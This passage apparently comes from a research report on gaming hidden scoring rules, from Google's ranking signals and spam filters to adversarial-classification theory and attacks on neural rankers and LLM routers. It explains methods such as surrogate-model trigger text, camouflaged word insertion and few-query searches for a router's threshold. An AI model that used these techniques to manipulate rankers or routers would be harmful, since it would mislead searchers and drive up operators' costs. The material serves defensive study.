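In June 2005 Google applied for a patent on a method that would make such experiments misleading. The US patent office granted one version in 2012 and a related one in 2014, according to Search Engine Journal. Normally, a page that gains links moves to its new score as soon as the search engine recalculates. With the patented method, a "rank transition function" first moves the page through a series of temporary scores, though nothing else about it has changed.

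One version makes the score behave like a weight on a spring with a damper. In standard notation this is

P″ = k₁(R − P) − k₂P′,

where R is the score the page has earned, P is the score the search engine actually uses, and P′ and P″ are its speed and acceleration. The constants k₁ and k₂ determine how quickly P settles at R. In the patent's illustration this takes about 70 days. In another version the score first moves the wrong way, falling for roughly 20 days before it climbs to the new level.

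In the example in Google's patent, a spammer's new links should raise a page's score from 0.60 to 0.66. Under the first version, a spammer who checks after two weeks sees little movement and may add more links. Under the second, they find the score below 0.60, conclude that the links did harm, and lose the gain if they remove them. Both reactions help Google identify the spammer, because honest owners have little reason to keep adding and removing links in step with the score. Google could then give a suspicious page larger or random swings in score and watch how its owner reacts.

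If each test takes 70 days, a spammer could try about five changes a year on one page, one after another. Testing on several pages at once would not entirely solve the problem, because the search engine could choose a different transition function for each page or site, or pick one at random.

Google patented the method but may not have used it. Search Engine Journal asserts that every SEO professional has experienced rank transition at some point. They may well have seen delays and unexpected drops, but these also occur when a search engine is slow to revisit a page or changes another part of the ranking during the test. The method would hurt honest site owners, who might undo a real improvement after seeing their page fall. A router operator could not copy the delay, because a user who asks a hard question needs a good answer right away. The operator could only withhold information about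 the router's choices from users or make it less precise.

### What the trial and the leak revealed

The best evidence on what outsiders had missed comes from the October 2023 testimony of Pandu Nayak, Google's vice-president of search, in the American government's antitrust case, *United States of America et al. v. Google LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, opinion issued August 2024). In an exchange printed in SparkToro's *An Anonymous Source Shared Thousands of Leaked Google Search API Documents* (2024), a government lawyer asked him about Navboost, a system that adjusts rankings according to which results people click. Nayak agreed that it was a ranking signal and dated it to around 2005, or possibly earlier. Navboost used 18 months of clicks at a time, and later 13, according to King's *Secrets from the Algorithm* (2024).

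SparkToro and King were also the first to publish analyses of a large leak of internal documentation for Google's search systems. The documentation was publicly available on the code-sharing site GitHub from 27 March to 7 May 2024, apparently by accident. It described 14,014 attributes, or pieces of data, in 2,596 modules. Google confirmed that the documents were real but warned against making assumptions based on "out-of-context, outdated, or incomplete information", according to MediaPost's *Google Says Leaked Search Docs Are Real, But Cautions Industry On Context*. ProMarket compared the leak to a list of ingredients without the recipe, because it did not show how much weight each attribute had in ranking.

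These disclosures can be compared with four lists of what people outside Google believed affected its rankings. Rand Fishkin, who later co-founded SparkToro, published one in October 2005, scoring each factor out of five according to his own opinion. Search Engine Roundtable's *The Search Engine Ranking Factors by SEOmoz* (2005) reported that he gave 4.57 to the title tag, 4.46 to the anchor text of links and 4.38 to the words in the document. Su and colleagues collected the other three: a 2007 survey of 37 SEO experts, a poll of interested internet users, and one marketer's personal top ten. Links took seven of the ten places on the experts' list, three on the users' and one on the marketer's. The marketer thought that an entry in Yahoo's web directory improved a site's rank on Google.

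None of these three lists mentions clicks, although Navboost was probably already running and Bifet and colleagues had suspected in 2005 that search logs affected rankings. Fishkin tested the effect of clicks between 2013 and 2015, and Google's representatives dismissed the results. King recounts that Gary Illyes, a Google analyst, called such theories "generally made up crap". The leaked documentation describes counts of "good" clicks, "bad" clicks, and clicks on the result where a searcher stayed longest. It also mentions "squashed" clicks, which King takes to mean that Google limits how much any single large signal can count. If so, Google had made the signal harder to fake as well as hiding it.

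Nayak's testimony established that Google used clicks. The evidence for other disputed signals is weaker because it comes only from the leak. Google's staff had denied having a score for the authority of a whole site, but the leaked documentation lists an attribute called "siteAuthority" and names a ranking system that applies it. They had also denied that Google holds new sites back in a "sandbox", but one attribute records a site's age "to sandbox fresh spam in serving time". King treats this as proof that the sandbox exists, but the wording would also fit a narrower practice of holding back only new sites that look like spam. The leak also shows that Google stores a count of each site's views in its Chrome browser, but not how the ranking uses it. SparkToro thinks that attributes were probably in use unless the documentation marked them as obsolete, but warns readers not to treat any of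 them as proof.

Outsiders were therefore right about text and links early on. They were late to learn about clicks, and they never learned the weights. This was enough for spammers, who only needed to find one signal that was cheap to fake and to know which way it worked. J.C. Penney's planted links exploited anchor text, which Fishkin had put second on his list five years earlier. The prediction that outsiders infer hidden rules is thus accurate for search if it means finding a usable weakness. Someone attacking a router may need even less, because one score has to cross one threshold. (How many attempts this takes is a question for theory.)

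### Counting the spam that got through

A spammer's success is harder to measure than the accuracy of a guess about ranking signals. Researchers can sample pages from the whole web, which shows how much spam people produce, or from search results, which shows how much of it reaches searchers. The two amounts can differ greatly. *Multi-View Learning for Web Spam Detection* (Hadian and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2013) cites 2010 research by Cormack and colleagues for the claim that unfiltered search results would probably be mostly spam, and almost entirely spam for popular queries. If searchers mostly saw useful pages at the time, defenders were keeping a great deal of spam out of the results.

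Hadian and Minaei-Bidgoli used data from commercial Persian search engines. They sampled queries according to how often people searched for them. Several people judged each of the top ten results, and the majority decided whether a page was spam. This produced 5,512 labelled pages. Because of how the queries were sampled, mistakes on popular queries count for more than mistakes on rare ones.

They then built filters that used only the page itself. The first used 30 features, based largely on work by Fetterly, Manasse and Najork (2004) and by Ntoulas and colleagues (2006). One feature was how far the page could be compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. Two other filters used the page's words and every sequence of four characters. The first filter caught 56% of the spam, but only 49% of the pages it flagged were spam. A further program that combined the outputs of all three filters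 caught about the same share of spam, 55%, but 89% of the pages it flagged were spam.

For every 1,000 spam pages, the combined filter would catch 552 and miss 448, and it would wrongly flag about 67 honest pages. Combining the three filters differently would catch 652 but wrongly flag about 274, so catching 100 more spam pages would mean about 207 more false alarms. These tests also favoured the defenders, because the people who made the pages had never seen the filter and could not adapt to it.

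The false-positive rate depends on how common spam was in the sample:

false-positive rate = π/(1 − π) · r · (1/p − 1),

where π is the share of pages that are spam, r is the share of spam the filter catches, and p is the share of its flags that are correct. If a fifth of the pages were spam, to take an invented figure, the rate would be 1.7%. Now suppose that a router operator had a filter with the same catch rate and the same false-positive rate, and that one query in 1,000 contained trigger text. The filter would flag about 30 honest queries for each manipulated one it caught. A filter that works well on spam-ridden search results could be almost useless where manipulation is rare.

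All counts of this kind leave out the spam that the judges did not recognise. If the true share of spam is π and the judges recognise a fraction d of it, they will report a share of

m = d · π,

assuming they never mistake an honest page for spam. Suppose that spam stays at 12% of results, but better disguises reduce d from five sixths to one half. The reported share would then fall from 10% to 6%, and the defenders would seem to be winning when nothing had improved except the disguises. Training a filter on the judges' labels does not solve this, because the filter learns only from the spam they recognised. Before *The New York Times* called, any count of the link schemes Google had caught would have left out J.C. Penney's thousands of links.

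Google's figures for the reach of Panda and Penguin count the searches whose results changed, even if the updates demoted the wrong pages, so they do not show how much spam was removed. To measure an update's effect on spam, researchers would have to judge the results of the same queries before the update, soon after it, and again some months later, when spammers had had time to respond.

Router operators can measure the waste their filters miss. They can take a random sample of the queries sent to the strong model, run them through the weak model too, and check how often the weak model's answer would have been good enough. If that share rises, the router is wasting more money, even if nobody has recognised any trigger text. The audit would measure the waste more reliably than it would identify who was causing it, since honest users' questions can change too. Search spam is harder to measure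 because whether a page deserved its rank is a matter of opinion, and a skilful imitation can fool the judges.

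## What theory says about gaming a hidden scoring rule

Computer scientists have studied contests between spammers and filters mathematically since the early 2000s, mostly for email. Their theorems apply wherever the assumptions hold, so they could give the prediction about routers a stronger basis than analogy. Some of the assumptions hold for search engines and routers, but others clearly don't.

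### A game with costs

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary, and named web search as another place where people play it. The adversary has a message x that the filter would block, and can change it to x′ at a cost W(x, x′). If getting a message through is worth U, the adversary finds the cheapest x′ that the filter accepts and sends it only if

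W(x, x′) < U.

A designer who knows these costs can work out the same disguise in advance. The improved filter therefore classifies an innocent-looking message partly by how likely it is to be a disguised version of more obvious spam.

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on 2,412 genuine messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer could add up to 20 words to each spam message. An ordinary filter missed 94 spam messages before the additions and all 481 afterwards. The improved filter missed 93 and flagged no genuine messages. When the spammer swapped words for synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the improved one missed 164.

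The game assumes that each side knows everything about the other, including the filter's parameters and the spammer's costs, which is not true in search or routing. It also assumes that only the adversary changes anything. That fits routers fairly well, since few honest people word their questions to influence a router's choice, but it does not fit search, where honest site owners rewrite their pages for Google all the time.

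Dalvi and colleagues also let the spammer and the filter take turns adapting, and the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Words that the spammer added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them. After another round of training, the filter treated those words as harmless again, and the spammer went back to them. This agrees with the claim that manipulation adapts to each defence, though the cycle depends on the spammer studying only the latest filter and the filter being trained only on the latest messages. A router operator who retrains only on recent traffic could make old trigger text effective again in the same way.

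### Finding a cheap input without knowing the rule

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the rule. Their attacker can only submit inputs and see whether the classifier accepts them. The attacker starts with one accepted input, one rejected input, and an ideal input z, such as the sales pitch a spammer would most like to send. Any other input x has the cost

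a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the i-th feature of x (for example, whether a certain word is present) and aᵢ is the price of changing it.

The attacker's goal is to find an accepted input whose cost is at most k times the lowest cost of any accepted input. Lowd and Meek call a class of rules "ACRE k-learnable" (ACRE stands for adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some method always reaches this goal within a limited number of queries. That limit must be a polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the rule and the two starting inputs.

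They proved their main results for linear classifiers, which reject an input if a weighted sum of its features exceeds a threshold. Suppose first that the features can take any numerical value. The attacker starts with a rejected input and changes its features one at a time to match an accepted one. The change that flips the decision identifies a feature that affects it. The attacker adjusts this feature to find an input at the boundary, then measures how far each other feature has to move to flip the decision again. A feature that needs only a small move has a large weight. The best disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, and the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like.

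If the features are yes-or-no, such as the presence of a word, the rule is much harder to reconstruct but can still be easy to get around. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the outcome is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. But if all changes count equally, the attacker can still find a message that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes. They start from an accepted message and keep undoing single changes, or replacing two changes with one, as long as the filter accepts the result.

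Lowd and Meek tried this on two spam filters they had trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the minimum cost, and the worst was 50% above it. When the attacker could choose from 23,000 dictionary words, finding a disguise took a median of 261,000 queries for one filter and 119,000 for the other. With 1,000 random words, the easier filter still took about 9,000. These figures exclude the runs in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other. Lowd and Meek had designed the method to be easy to analyse, and said an attacker who knew the field could succeed with far fewer queries.

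A router attacker may find a 9,000-query search worthwhile if the resulting trigger text also works on other questions. Spread over 90,000 later upgrades, the search would average a tenth of a query per upgrade. A spammer who has to find a new disguise for every message can't reuse earlier searches in this way.

The assumption that attackers can ask freely and get a clear yes or no fits routing services that name the chosen model in each response. It fits search poorly, because a site owner must wait for the search engine to revisit a page and then sees only its position among competitors. The assumption of a linear rule fits neither search nor routing. Su and colleagues found that a single weighted sum reproduced Google's results badly, and many routers use a language model to turn the query into numbers, so one added word changes many of them at once. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing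 Classifiers* extends the result to rules for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. Nobody has shown that a router's regions are convex. An attacker can still use trial and error on a router, but has no guarantee of how long it will take or how good the result will be.

### Locating a threshold in ten answers

Suppose an attacker has 1,024 versions of a query, each scoring a little higher than the one before. They know that the last version reaches the strong model and want to find the first that does. They send number 512. If the strong model answers, the version they want is among the first 512, and otherwise it is among the last 512. Each answer halves the number of candidates, and since 2¹⁰ = 1,024, ten answers leave one. No method can guarantee success with nine, because nine yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 512 cases.

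A router could provide ten answers within a few minutes. With the 70-day delay illustrated in Google's patent on rank transitions, getting ten answers from a search engine would take almost two years.

The operator could also reverse the router's choice at random with probability p. Lowd and Meek left noisy classifiers as an open question, but this simple case is easy to work out. The attacker sends each version n times and takes the majority answer. To be at least 95% sure of the final result, they can allow an error of about 0.5% at each of the ten steps. At p = 10%, five repeats give an error of 0.86%, which is too high, while seven give 0.27%, so the attacker needs 70 queries instead of ten.

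The noise also affects everyone else. Take the operator from the earlier example, who normally sends 5% of queries to a strong model that costs 25 times as much as the weak one:

| Chance that a choice is reversed | Repeats per step | Attacker's queries | Strong-model share | Bill compared with no noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 10 | 5% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 7 | 70 | 14% | 2.0 |
| 25% | 23 | 230 | 27.5% | 3.5 |
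| 40% | about 165 | about 1,650 | 41% | 4.9 |

At 10% noise, one hard question in ten goes to the weak model, and enough easy ones go to the strong model to raise its share of traffic by nine percentage points and double the bill. Attackers would have to move 9% of all traffic to the strong model to raise the bill as much, and they can still do so despite the noise by sending 60 more queries.

More noise does slow the attacker down. The chance that the majority is wrong is at most

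exp(−n(1 − 2p)²/2),

so the number of repeats needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2p)². It becomes very large only as p approaches 50%, when the router is close to tossing a coin.

The operator could save money by reversing only the choices that favour the strong model. Some hard questions would still get worse answers, and the attacker's job would become easier, because a single response from the strong model would prove that the version was above the threshold. At p = 10%, three repeats per step would be plenty, or at most 30 queries in total.

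Repeating a query helps the attacker only if the router makes a fresh random choice each time. If the router always treats the same text the same way, the attacker has to vary the wording slightly. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) distinguishes randomising from ordinary secrecy, where the rule is fixed but the people facing it don't know what it is. An attacker can remove that uncertainty entirely by querying the rule. If the rule is randomised, the attacker can learn the odds but still can't know the outcome of the next query in advance.

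Searching for the threshold is worthwhile only if a higher score has a drawback, for example because longer trigger text makes the answer worse. Otherwise, anyone who can add text can just send version 1,024.

### When changing the input is almost free

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, put the cost of changing an input at the centre of their model. One player, the Jury, publishes a rule f that gives each input the value 1 (accepted) or −1 (rejected). The other, the Contestant, has an input x and changes it to whichever x′ maximises

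f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where c is the cost of the change. The Jury wants its decisions to be right about the original inputs.

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, so the Contestant changes a rejected input only if some accepted input costs less than 2 to reach. If every change costs less than that, a rule f that accepts even one input in effect accepts everyone, because everyone can move to that input. The only alternative is to accept nothing. For a router, this means sending every query to the strong model or every query to the weak one. If 30% of queries need the strong model, the operator does best by using the weak model for everything and being wrong 30% of the time.

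The operator's options shrink gradually as scores become easier to raise. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, queries above 0.6 need the strong model, and people will spend up to 2 units of effort to reach it. If raising a score by 0.1 takes 1 unit, people can gain up to 0.2, so a threshold of 0.8 lets through exactly the right queries. If it takes 0.5 units, they can gain 0.4, and the operator has to raise the threshold to 1, the top of the scale. If it takes 0.25 units, they can gain 0.8. Even a threshold of 1 then lets in every query above 0.2, so no threshold can separate the hard queries from the moderately easy ones.

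Under flat pricing, users don't pay for the extra tokens when they add text to a query. Finding the text takes effort, but only once if it works on many questions. After that, the remaining risk is that the odd text makes the answer worse, so c may be close to zero for each further query.

That alone doesn't cause the collapse to all or nothing, because the user still wants an answer to the original question and, in the model, loses more by changing it than the upgrade is worth. The collapse happens only if nearly every easy question has some harmless addition that takes it over the threshold, and experiments have to establish whether that is true.

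Raising the threshold also has a drawback for routers that Hardt and colleagues' model leaves out. In the example with the threshold at 0.8, a hard query that scores 0.7 gets the strong model only if its author adds text. Hardt and colleagues assume that everyone does this when it leaves them better off. Commercial site owners come close, since many of them hire consultants to improve their rankings, but a student with a hard physics problem has probably never heard of the router. A higher threshold would send the student to the weak model, while manipulators would still get the strong one. Hardt and colleagues also assume that everyone knows the scoring rule, which is true of neither search engines nor routers.

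Hardt and colleagues' more encouraging theorem concerns what they call separable costs:

c(x, y) = max(0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)).

In a simple case, raising each feature takes a certain amount of effort and lowering it takes none. The Jury can then do as well as possible by adding up the features, weighted by the effort needed to raise them, and setting a threshold on the total. Features that take no effort to change get no weight. Search engines did something similar when they shifted weight from words to links. The equivalent for a router would be to score only the question the user needs answered, but it would first have to separate that question from the text around it.

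*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic because they make it free to change one input into another in one direction, whichever two inputs are chosen. This is a serious objection for routers, because changing a tax question into a chess question, or the reverse, leaves the user without the answer they wanted, so neither change is free. Hardt and colleagues proved that without separable costs, even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) adds that finding even a locally best rule is PLS-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of search problems with no known fast method. These results hardly matter when changing an input is nearly free, since the best rule is then easy to find and almost useless.

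### What secrecy costs the defender

Hardt and colleagues wrote that "secrecy is not a robust solution to the problem", because rules leak and outsiders can learn from the decisions they see. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, went further and asked whether secrecy could make the defender's own decisions worse. In their model, users see a sample of other people's inputs and outcomes, use it to form an estimate g of the true rule f, and change their inputs to satisfy g. The "price of opacity" is

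err(f, g) − err(f, f),

the defender's error when users respond to their estimate minus the error when they know the rule. A positive price means that publishing the rule would have been better.

One of their examples shows how a small error about the threshold can cause many wrong rejections. Scores follow a standard bell curve, everyone above 0 deserves acceptance, and people are willing to raise their scores by up to 2. The right threshold is therefore 2, and if everyone knows it, the defender makes no mistakes. Now suppose people believe it is 1.9. The error looks small, because only 0.6% of the population has a score between 1.9 and 2. But everyone who deserves acceptance and starts below 1.9 raises their score to exactly 1.9 and is rejected. So are those who started between 1.9 and 2 and saw no need to raise their scores. Together, the two groups make up 48% of the population. If people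 instead believe the threshold is 2.1, only the 4% with scores between 0 and 0.1 are wrongly rejected, because they think they can't reach it and don't try.

The general theorem concerns the set E of people whose outcome depends on whether they respond to f or to g. The price is positive whenever

P(E) > 2 · err(f, f),

where P(E) is the share of the population in E. To see why, let E⁻ be the part of E where secrecy happens to correct a mistake. In the rest of E it causes one, so the price is P(E) − 2P(E⁻). The published rule gets everyone in E⁻ wrong, so P(E⁻) can't be larger than err(f, f).

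On 20,222 loan requests from the lending site Prosper, Ghalme and colleagues found that hiding the scoring rule raised its error rate by about nine percentage points when users saw few examples, and by about four points when each user saw 4,096. They used real loan data but simulated the users' responses, so the results don't show how borrowers would behave. Hiding the rule can also reduce error, as it did for a population that mixed two bell curves. Their theorem covers a defender who hides a rule designed for people who know it, so it isn't evidence against a rule designed to be secret.

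Learning from other people's results fits search, where anyone can see which pages rank well. The rest of the argument depends on users doing just enough to pass. A company that pays for every link has reason to stop there, but someone who can add text to a query for free can aim so far above the threshold that a small error in their estimate makes no difference. Ghalme and colleagues prove that everyone in E would be accepted under the published rule and rejected under the secret one. A lender can lose good customers this way, but a router operator who worries mainly about the bill may welcome fewer upgrades.

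Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, reached a similar conclusion about rules that change over time. Their users can't see the current rule, so they respond to a weighted average of past ones, in which each rule counts γ times as much as the one that replaced it. In the worst case, hiding the current rule multiplies the defender's mistakes by about 1/(1 − γ), or tenfold if γ = 0.9. Even a defender who has found the right rule can keep making mistakes until users stop responding to the old ones. The number of mistakes also depends on how many different inputs users could turn into the same one, because the defender can't tell which of them it started as.

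This is a plausible picture of search because some advice about ranking is out of date, and it would also fit trigger text written for last year's router. But the theorem also assumes that the defender learns the right answer after every decision. Google has no right answer for how a page should rank. A router operator could get one only by running both models on the query, and doing that every time would defeat the router's purpose. The tenfold figure is also a worst case rather than a forecast.

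An operator can also reveal part of the rule. *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (Hikri and Rosenfeld, 2026) studies an operator that truthfully announces a set of possible rules without saying which one it will use. Users in the model are cautious and change their inputs only if they can satisfy every rule in the set. In one artificial example, announcing three possible rules instead of publishing a single rule raised accuracy from 88.4% to 99.2%.

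Hiding only the threshold does much less. Suppose people would normally raise their scores by up to r, and the defender reveals only that the threshold lies somewhere in a range of width b. To be sure of passing, people have to clear the top of the range. Hikri and Rosenfeld prove that this has the same effect as making scores harder to change, and that the largest increase worth making falls from r to no less than r − b. With r = 0.2 and b = 0.1, secrecy at most halves that increase. If scores are so easy to change that r = 10, the same b still leaves an increase of at least 9.9.

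Hikri and Rosenfeld's users also get only one attempt. This resembles search, where a failed trick may get the whole site penalized, more than routing, where someone who gets the weak model can add different text and ask again.

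## Controlled experiments on manipulated search rankings

Theorems about hidden rules rest on assumptions about how people respond to them. To see what people do, researchers have set up their own rankings, where they know the true rule and can record every edit. In some of these experiments, people or language models compete for first place by rewriting documents. In others, an attacker copies a neural ranker (a neural network that scores how well a document answers a query) and looks for text that fools the copy.

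### Students competing for first place

*Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (Raifer, Raiber and colleagues, 2017) describes a contest among 52 students on an information retrieval course. Usually five students competed on each of 31 queries. They all received the same example of a relevant document, and then wrote plain texts of up to 150 words. Over eight rounds, they saw how everyone's texts had ranked and edited their own. High ranks improved their course grades.

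The students did not know the scoring rule, which used LambdaMART, a ranking method built from many small decision trees. Among other things, it measured what share of the query's words appeared in the text, how varied the vocabulary was, and how much the text differed from the original example. People also marked down texts they considered stuffed with keywords, and anyone who copied a whole text came last.

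No student dominated the contest. Each had 24 chances to win, the best won 11 times, and only two never won. Losers mainly imitated the previous winner. Raifer and colleagues followed texts that lost at least four rounds in a row before winning, and found that these texts' features moved towards the winners' values, whether they had started above or below them. The students didn't know what these features were, but picked them up by borrowing from the winner's text. Before winning, texts generally came to contain more of the query's words and often had a less varied vocabulary, so they became more repetitive despite the penalty for keyword stuffing.

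Raifer and colleagues also showed why imitating the winner makes sense for an author who knows only that the scoring rule has a single peak, meaning that the score rises up to some best value of a feature and falls beyond it. Suppose three texts use a keyword 2, 5 and 9 times, and the one with 5 wins. The best number must then lie between 2 and 9, so both losing authors should move towards 5. If changes take a little effort, each loser minimises regret (the shortfall from what they could have gained had they known the rule) by moving only as far as the nearest value that might still be the best. The winner should change nothing. The real scoring rule had no single peak, but the students behaved much as if it did.

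Their imitation was regular enough to predict results. In rounds where the previous winner lost, a program that looked only at how the texts had changed, and how much they resembled the last winner, picked the new winner about 75% of the time. Random guesses were right 24% of the time. (Raifer and colleagues' headline accuracy of 87.8% also counts correctly predicted losers, and predicting that everyone would lose scores 75.3%.)

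The program and the students could see what had already beaten the hidden rule, so they didn't have to work out the rule itself. Site owners can do the same by reading the top results. A router's users rarely see each other's queries, so they have nothing to copy until somebody publishes trigger text that works.

Goren, Kurland and colleagues (2018), in *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations*, used the students' texts to study which scoring rules small edits disturb most. If a rule adds up weighted features, f(d) = w · d + b, an edit that changes the features by v can change the score by no more than the following limit:

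|f(d + v) − f(d)| ≤ ‖w‖ · ‖v‖,

where ‖w‖ is the overall size of the weights and ‖v‖ the size of the edit. Regularisation, a training technique that penalises large weights, reduces ‖w‖. This limit alone doesn't prove that rankings become steadier, since halving every weight also halves the gaps between documents and leaves their order as it was. But the rankings in the student data did become steadier with more regularisation. LambdaMART's rankings were also less steady than those of RankSVM, a simpler method that uses a weighted sum. Steadiness isn't enough to make a ranker good, of course, because a rule that ignored the text entirely would be perfectly steady.

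### Language models as competitors

Researchers soon automated the editing. *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2020) described a program that replaced one passage of a document with another to raise the document's rank under a hidden rule. *White Hat Search Engine Optimization using Large Language Models* (2025) described bots that prompted a language model to rewrite documents. The best bots outperformed both students and an earlier automatic method.

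These bots relied on prompting alone. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) instead trained models on the outcomes of ranking competitions, without any human-written text, so that the models learned which edits a ranker rewards. The trained models consistently beat earlier language-model competitors. They also did well under rankers not used in training and adapted to opponents who changed tactics. An attacker with such a model can generate new text when the old text stops working.

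Language models competing for rankings behave much like the students did. *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reviews contests between people, between people and language models, and between language models alone, and finds that competitors in all three imitate the winner, which makes their documents more alike. It also cites evidence that rankers based on language models favour text written by language models, which gives authors another reason to use them for writing. Simulators such as *CSP* (2025) now let researchers run these contests without recruiting participants.

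In most contests, documents compete on one query at a time. A real page may have to rank for many differently worded searches, so success in a contest may not carry over to the web. *Competitive Retrieval* (2024) uses game theory to analyse authors who want one document to rank highly for several queries.

### Copying a hidden ranker

In *PRADA*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) attacked a ranker built on BERT, the type of small language model that one of the RouteLLM routers also uses. They sent the ranker all the test queries from a public benchmark and recorded 100 results for each. They used these results to train a surrogate model to place the ranker's first result above the other 99. With the surrogate, they found the words that most affected a document's score, up to 50 in a long document and 20 in a short passage, and chose a synonym for each. They then tried the synonyms one by one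 on the real ranker and kept only those that improved the document's rank, which took up to 50 more queries per document.

Wu and colleagues tested this on 200 search queries, using nine documents per query that initially ranked between 11th and 100th. The rank improved for 96.7% of long documents and 91.4% of short passages. Any improvement counted as a success, even a rise of one place, so these figures give little indication of how many documents reached a position where people would click on them. In the one example the paper prints, a page about Japan's government rose from 60th to 35th.

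Plain keyword repetition succeeded almost as often as synonyms on long documents (93.1%) and more often on short ones (99.5%), but synonyms were harder to notice. An existing detector for keyword spam caught 7% to 19% of the documents with synonyms and 81% to 99% of those with repeated keywords, depending on its threshold. Human judges thought 85% of the documents with synonyms looked normal, compared with 88% of unaltered documents and 6% of those with repeated keywords.

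Most of the success seems to have come from watching the target's responses rather than from the surrogate. When Wu and colleagues replaced the surrogate's guidance on synonyms with random guidance, success on long documents fell only from 96.7% to 94.7%. Choosing the words to replace at random lowered it to 86.1%. Swapping all the important words at once, without checking each change against the target, lowered it to 39.6%, but this version could also use words that weren't synonyms, so the missing checks may not explain the whole drop. A live search engine gives responses far more slowly than a router does.

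Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022) relied much more on a copy of the target ranker in *Order-Disorder*. They sent about 7,000 queries to a target built on MiniLM, a compact language model, and trained the copy on 2.7 million comparisons between passages in the results. The copy and the target agreed on 77% of their top ten results, compared with 75% for two models that differed only in their random starting points.

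Once the surrogate had been trained on the target's results, access to the target's training data made little difference. A surrogate first trained on some of that data agreed with the target 77.2% of the time, compared with 77.0% for one first trained on different data. The training data was much less useful without the results. Trigger text from a model trained on the data but not on the target's rankings moved only 2.4% of passages into the top 50, compared with 10.2% for trigger text from the surrogate. Shafran and colleagues assume their router attacker is in this weaker position, with similar training data and no queries to the target.

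To create trigger text, Liu and colleagues added six words to the front of a passage, choosing each word to maximise

s + 0.1 · log P + 0.8 · N,

where s is the surrogate's score, P is the probability that a language model assigns to the text so far, and N is another model's estimate of how likely it is that the trigger and the passage belong together. The last two terms are camouflage. Without them, the search finds whatever pleases the ranker, however strange it looks. Liu and colleagues tried the results on the five lowest of 1,000 passages for each of 100 queries.

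| Text added to the passage | Passages that rose | Passages that reached the top 100 | Share that people thought looked normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query itself | 100% | over 80% | 10% |
| Trigger text without camouflage | 97.6% | 33.4% | 12% |
| Trigger text with camouflage | 92.2% | 15.2% | 70% |

In one case, the target ranker placed a passage about the French and Indian War 998th for a question about a volcanic eruption. Adding the words "is known as torvolf" raised it to 65th. Against a larger BERT ranker, 21.6% of passages with camouflaged triggers reached the top 100. The introduction to *Order-Disorder* gives higher figures, with nearly 98% of passages raised and nearly 40% reaching the top 100. Those figures match results for triggers without the full camouflage, on two different targets.

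Attacks developed on a copy of one ranker also worked poorly against a different ranker. When Liu and colleagues prepared camouflaged triggers on a copy of the BERT ranker and used them on the MiniLM ranker, only 6.0% of passages reached the top 100.

Triggers without camouflage had clearly higher perplexity than genuine passages, but camouflaged triggers overlapped with genuine passages, so a perplexity filter strict enough to catch them would also flag genuine ones. A keyword-spam detector caught 4% of the camouflaged triggers at its loosest setting and 86% at its strictest. Liu and colleagues warn that the strict setting may cause more false alarms, but they didn't count them. Even so, a filter that forced attackers to use camouflage would have cut the share of passages reaching the top 100 by more than half.

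The two experiments show that preparing text on a surrogate is older than the attacks on routers and works on another kind of language-based scoring rule, but they don't show that spammers have used the method. Both teams attacked rankers that they ran themselves, which reordered a fixed list of 100 or 1,000 texts. A live search engine also uses links, clicks and a site's reputation, which don't change when somebody swaps a synonym. Wu and colleagues left an attack on a real search engine for future research. Spammers could also buy links or rent space on a trusted site, which was simpler than training a neural network.

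### Attacks that need fewer queries

*Adversarial Attacks against Neural Ranking Models via In-Context Learning* (Bigdeli, 2025) describes a more recent attack that needs no surrogate model. The attacker shows a language model a few examples of harmful documents and asks for a new one. The resulting documents contained false health information, yet they consistently outranked accurate documents on four neural rankers and were hard to detect.

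In *Led to Mislead*, Bigdeli, Khosrojerdi and colleagues (2026) argue that surrogates take substantial resources to build and are unreliable when they differ from the target ranker. They had a language model write sentences for insertion into a document, tried them at various positions, and recorded how the document's rank changed. They then trained a model on the results, first to reproduce the successful sentences and then to prefer those that raised the rank most. The attacker has to query the target during training, but the trained model can then write a sentence in a single pass for each later attack without further queries. It beat earlier attacks on three standard benchmarks, and its sentences also worked on rankers built on large language models.

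A surrogate can still be enough on its own, at least for the easier goal of hiding a page. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) assume an attacker who can add a few tokens to a public page, such as a wiki article, but can't query the search system and doesn't know what people will search for. The attacker asks a language model for likely queries, then uses the surrogate to find tokens that make the page look unrelated to all of them.

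Li and colleagues explain transfer between models by the fact that good retrieval models all turn texts on the same topic into similar lists of numbers. If the added tokens move a page outside its topic on one good model, they will probably do so on another. How well this works depends on how distinct the topic is. On one model, 91.7% of texts on other topics were clearly separate (by a similarity gap of at least 0.2) from texts about chemical engineering, but only 33.9% were clearly separate from texts about comedy films.

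The attack worked on several popular retrieval systems based on large language models. According to Li and colleagues, older attacks designed for BERT-sized models are ineffective against these systems. Hiding a page is probably easier than promoting it, because the attacker only has to make the page irrelevant rather than get it to beat every competitor. The result is therefore not strong evidence that someone could reach first place without any queries.

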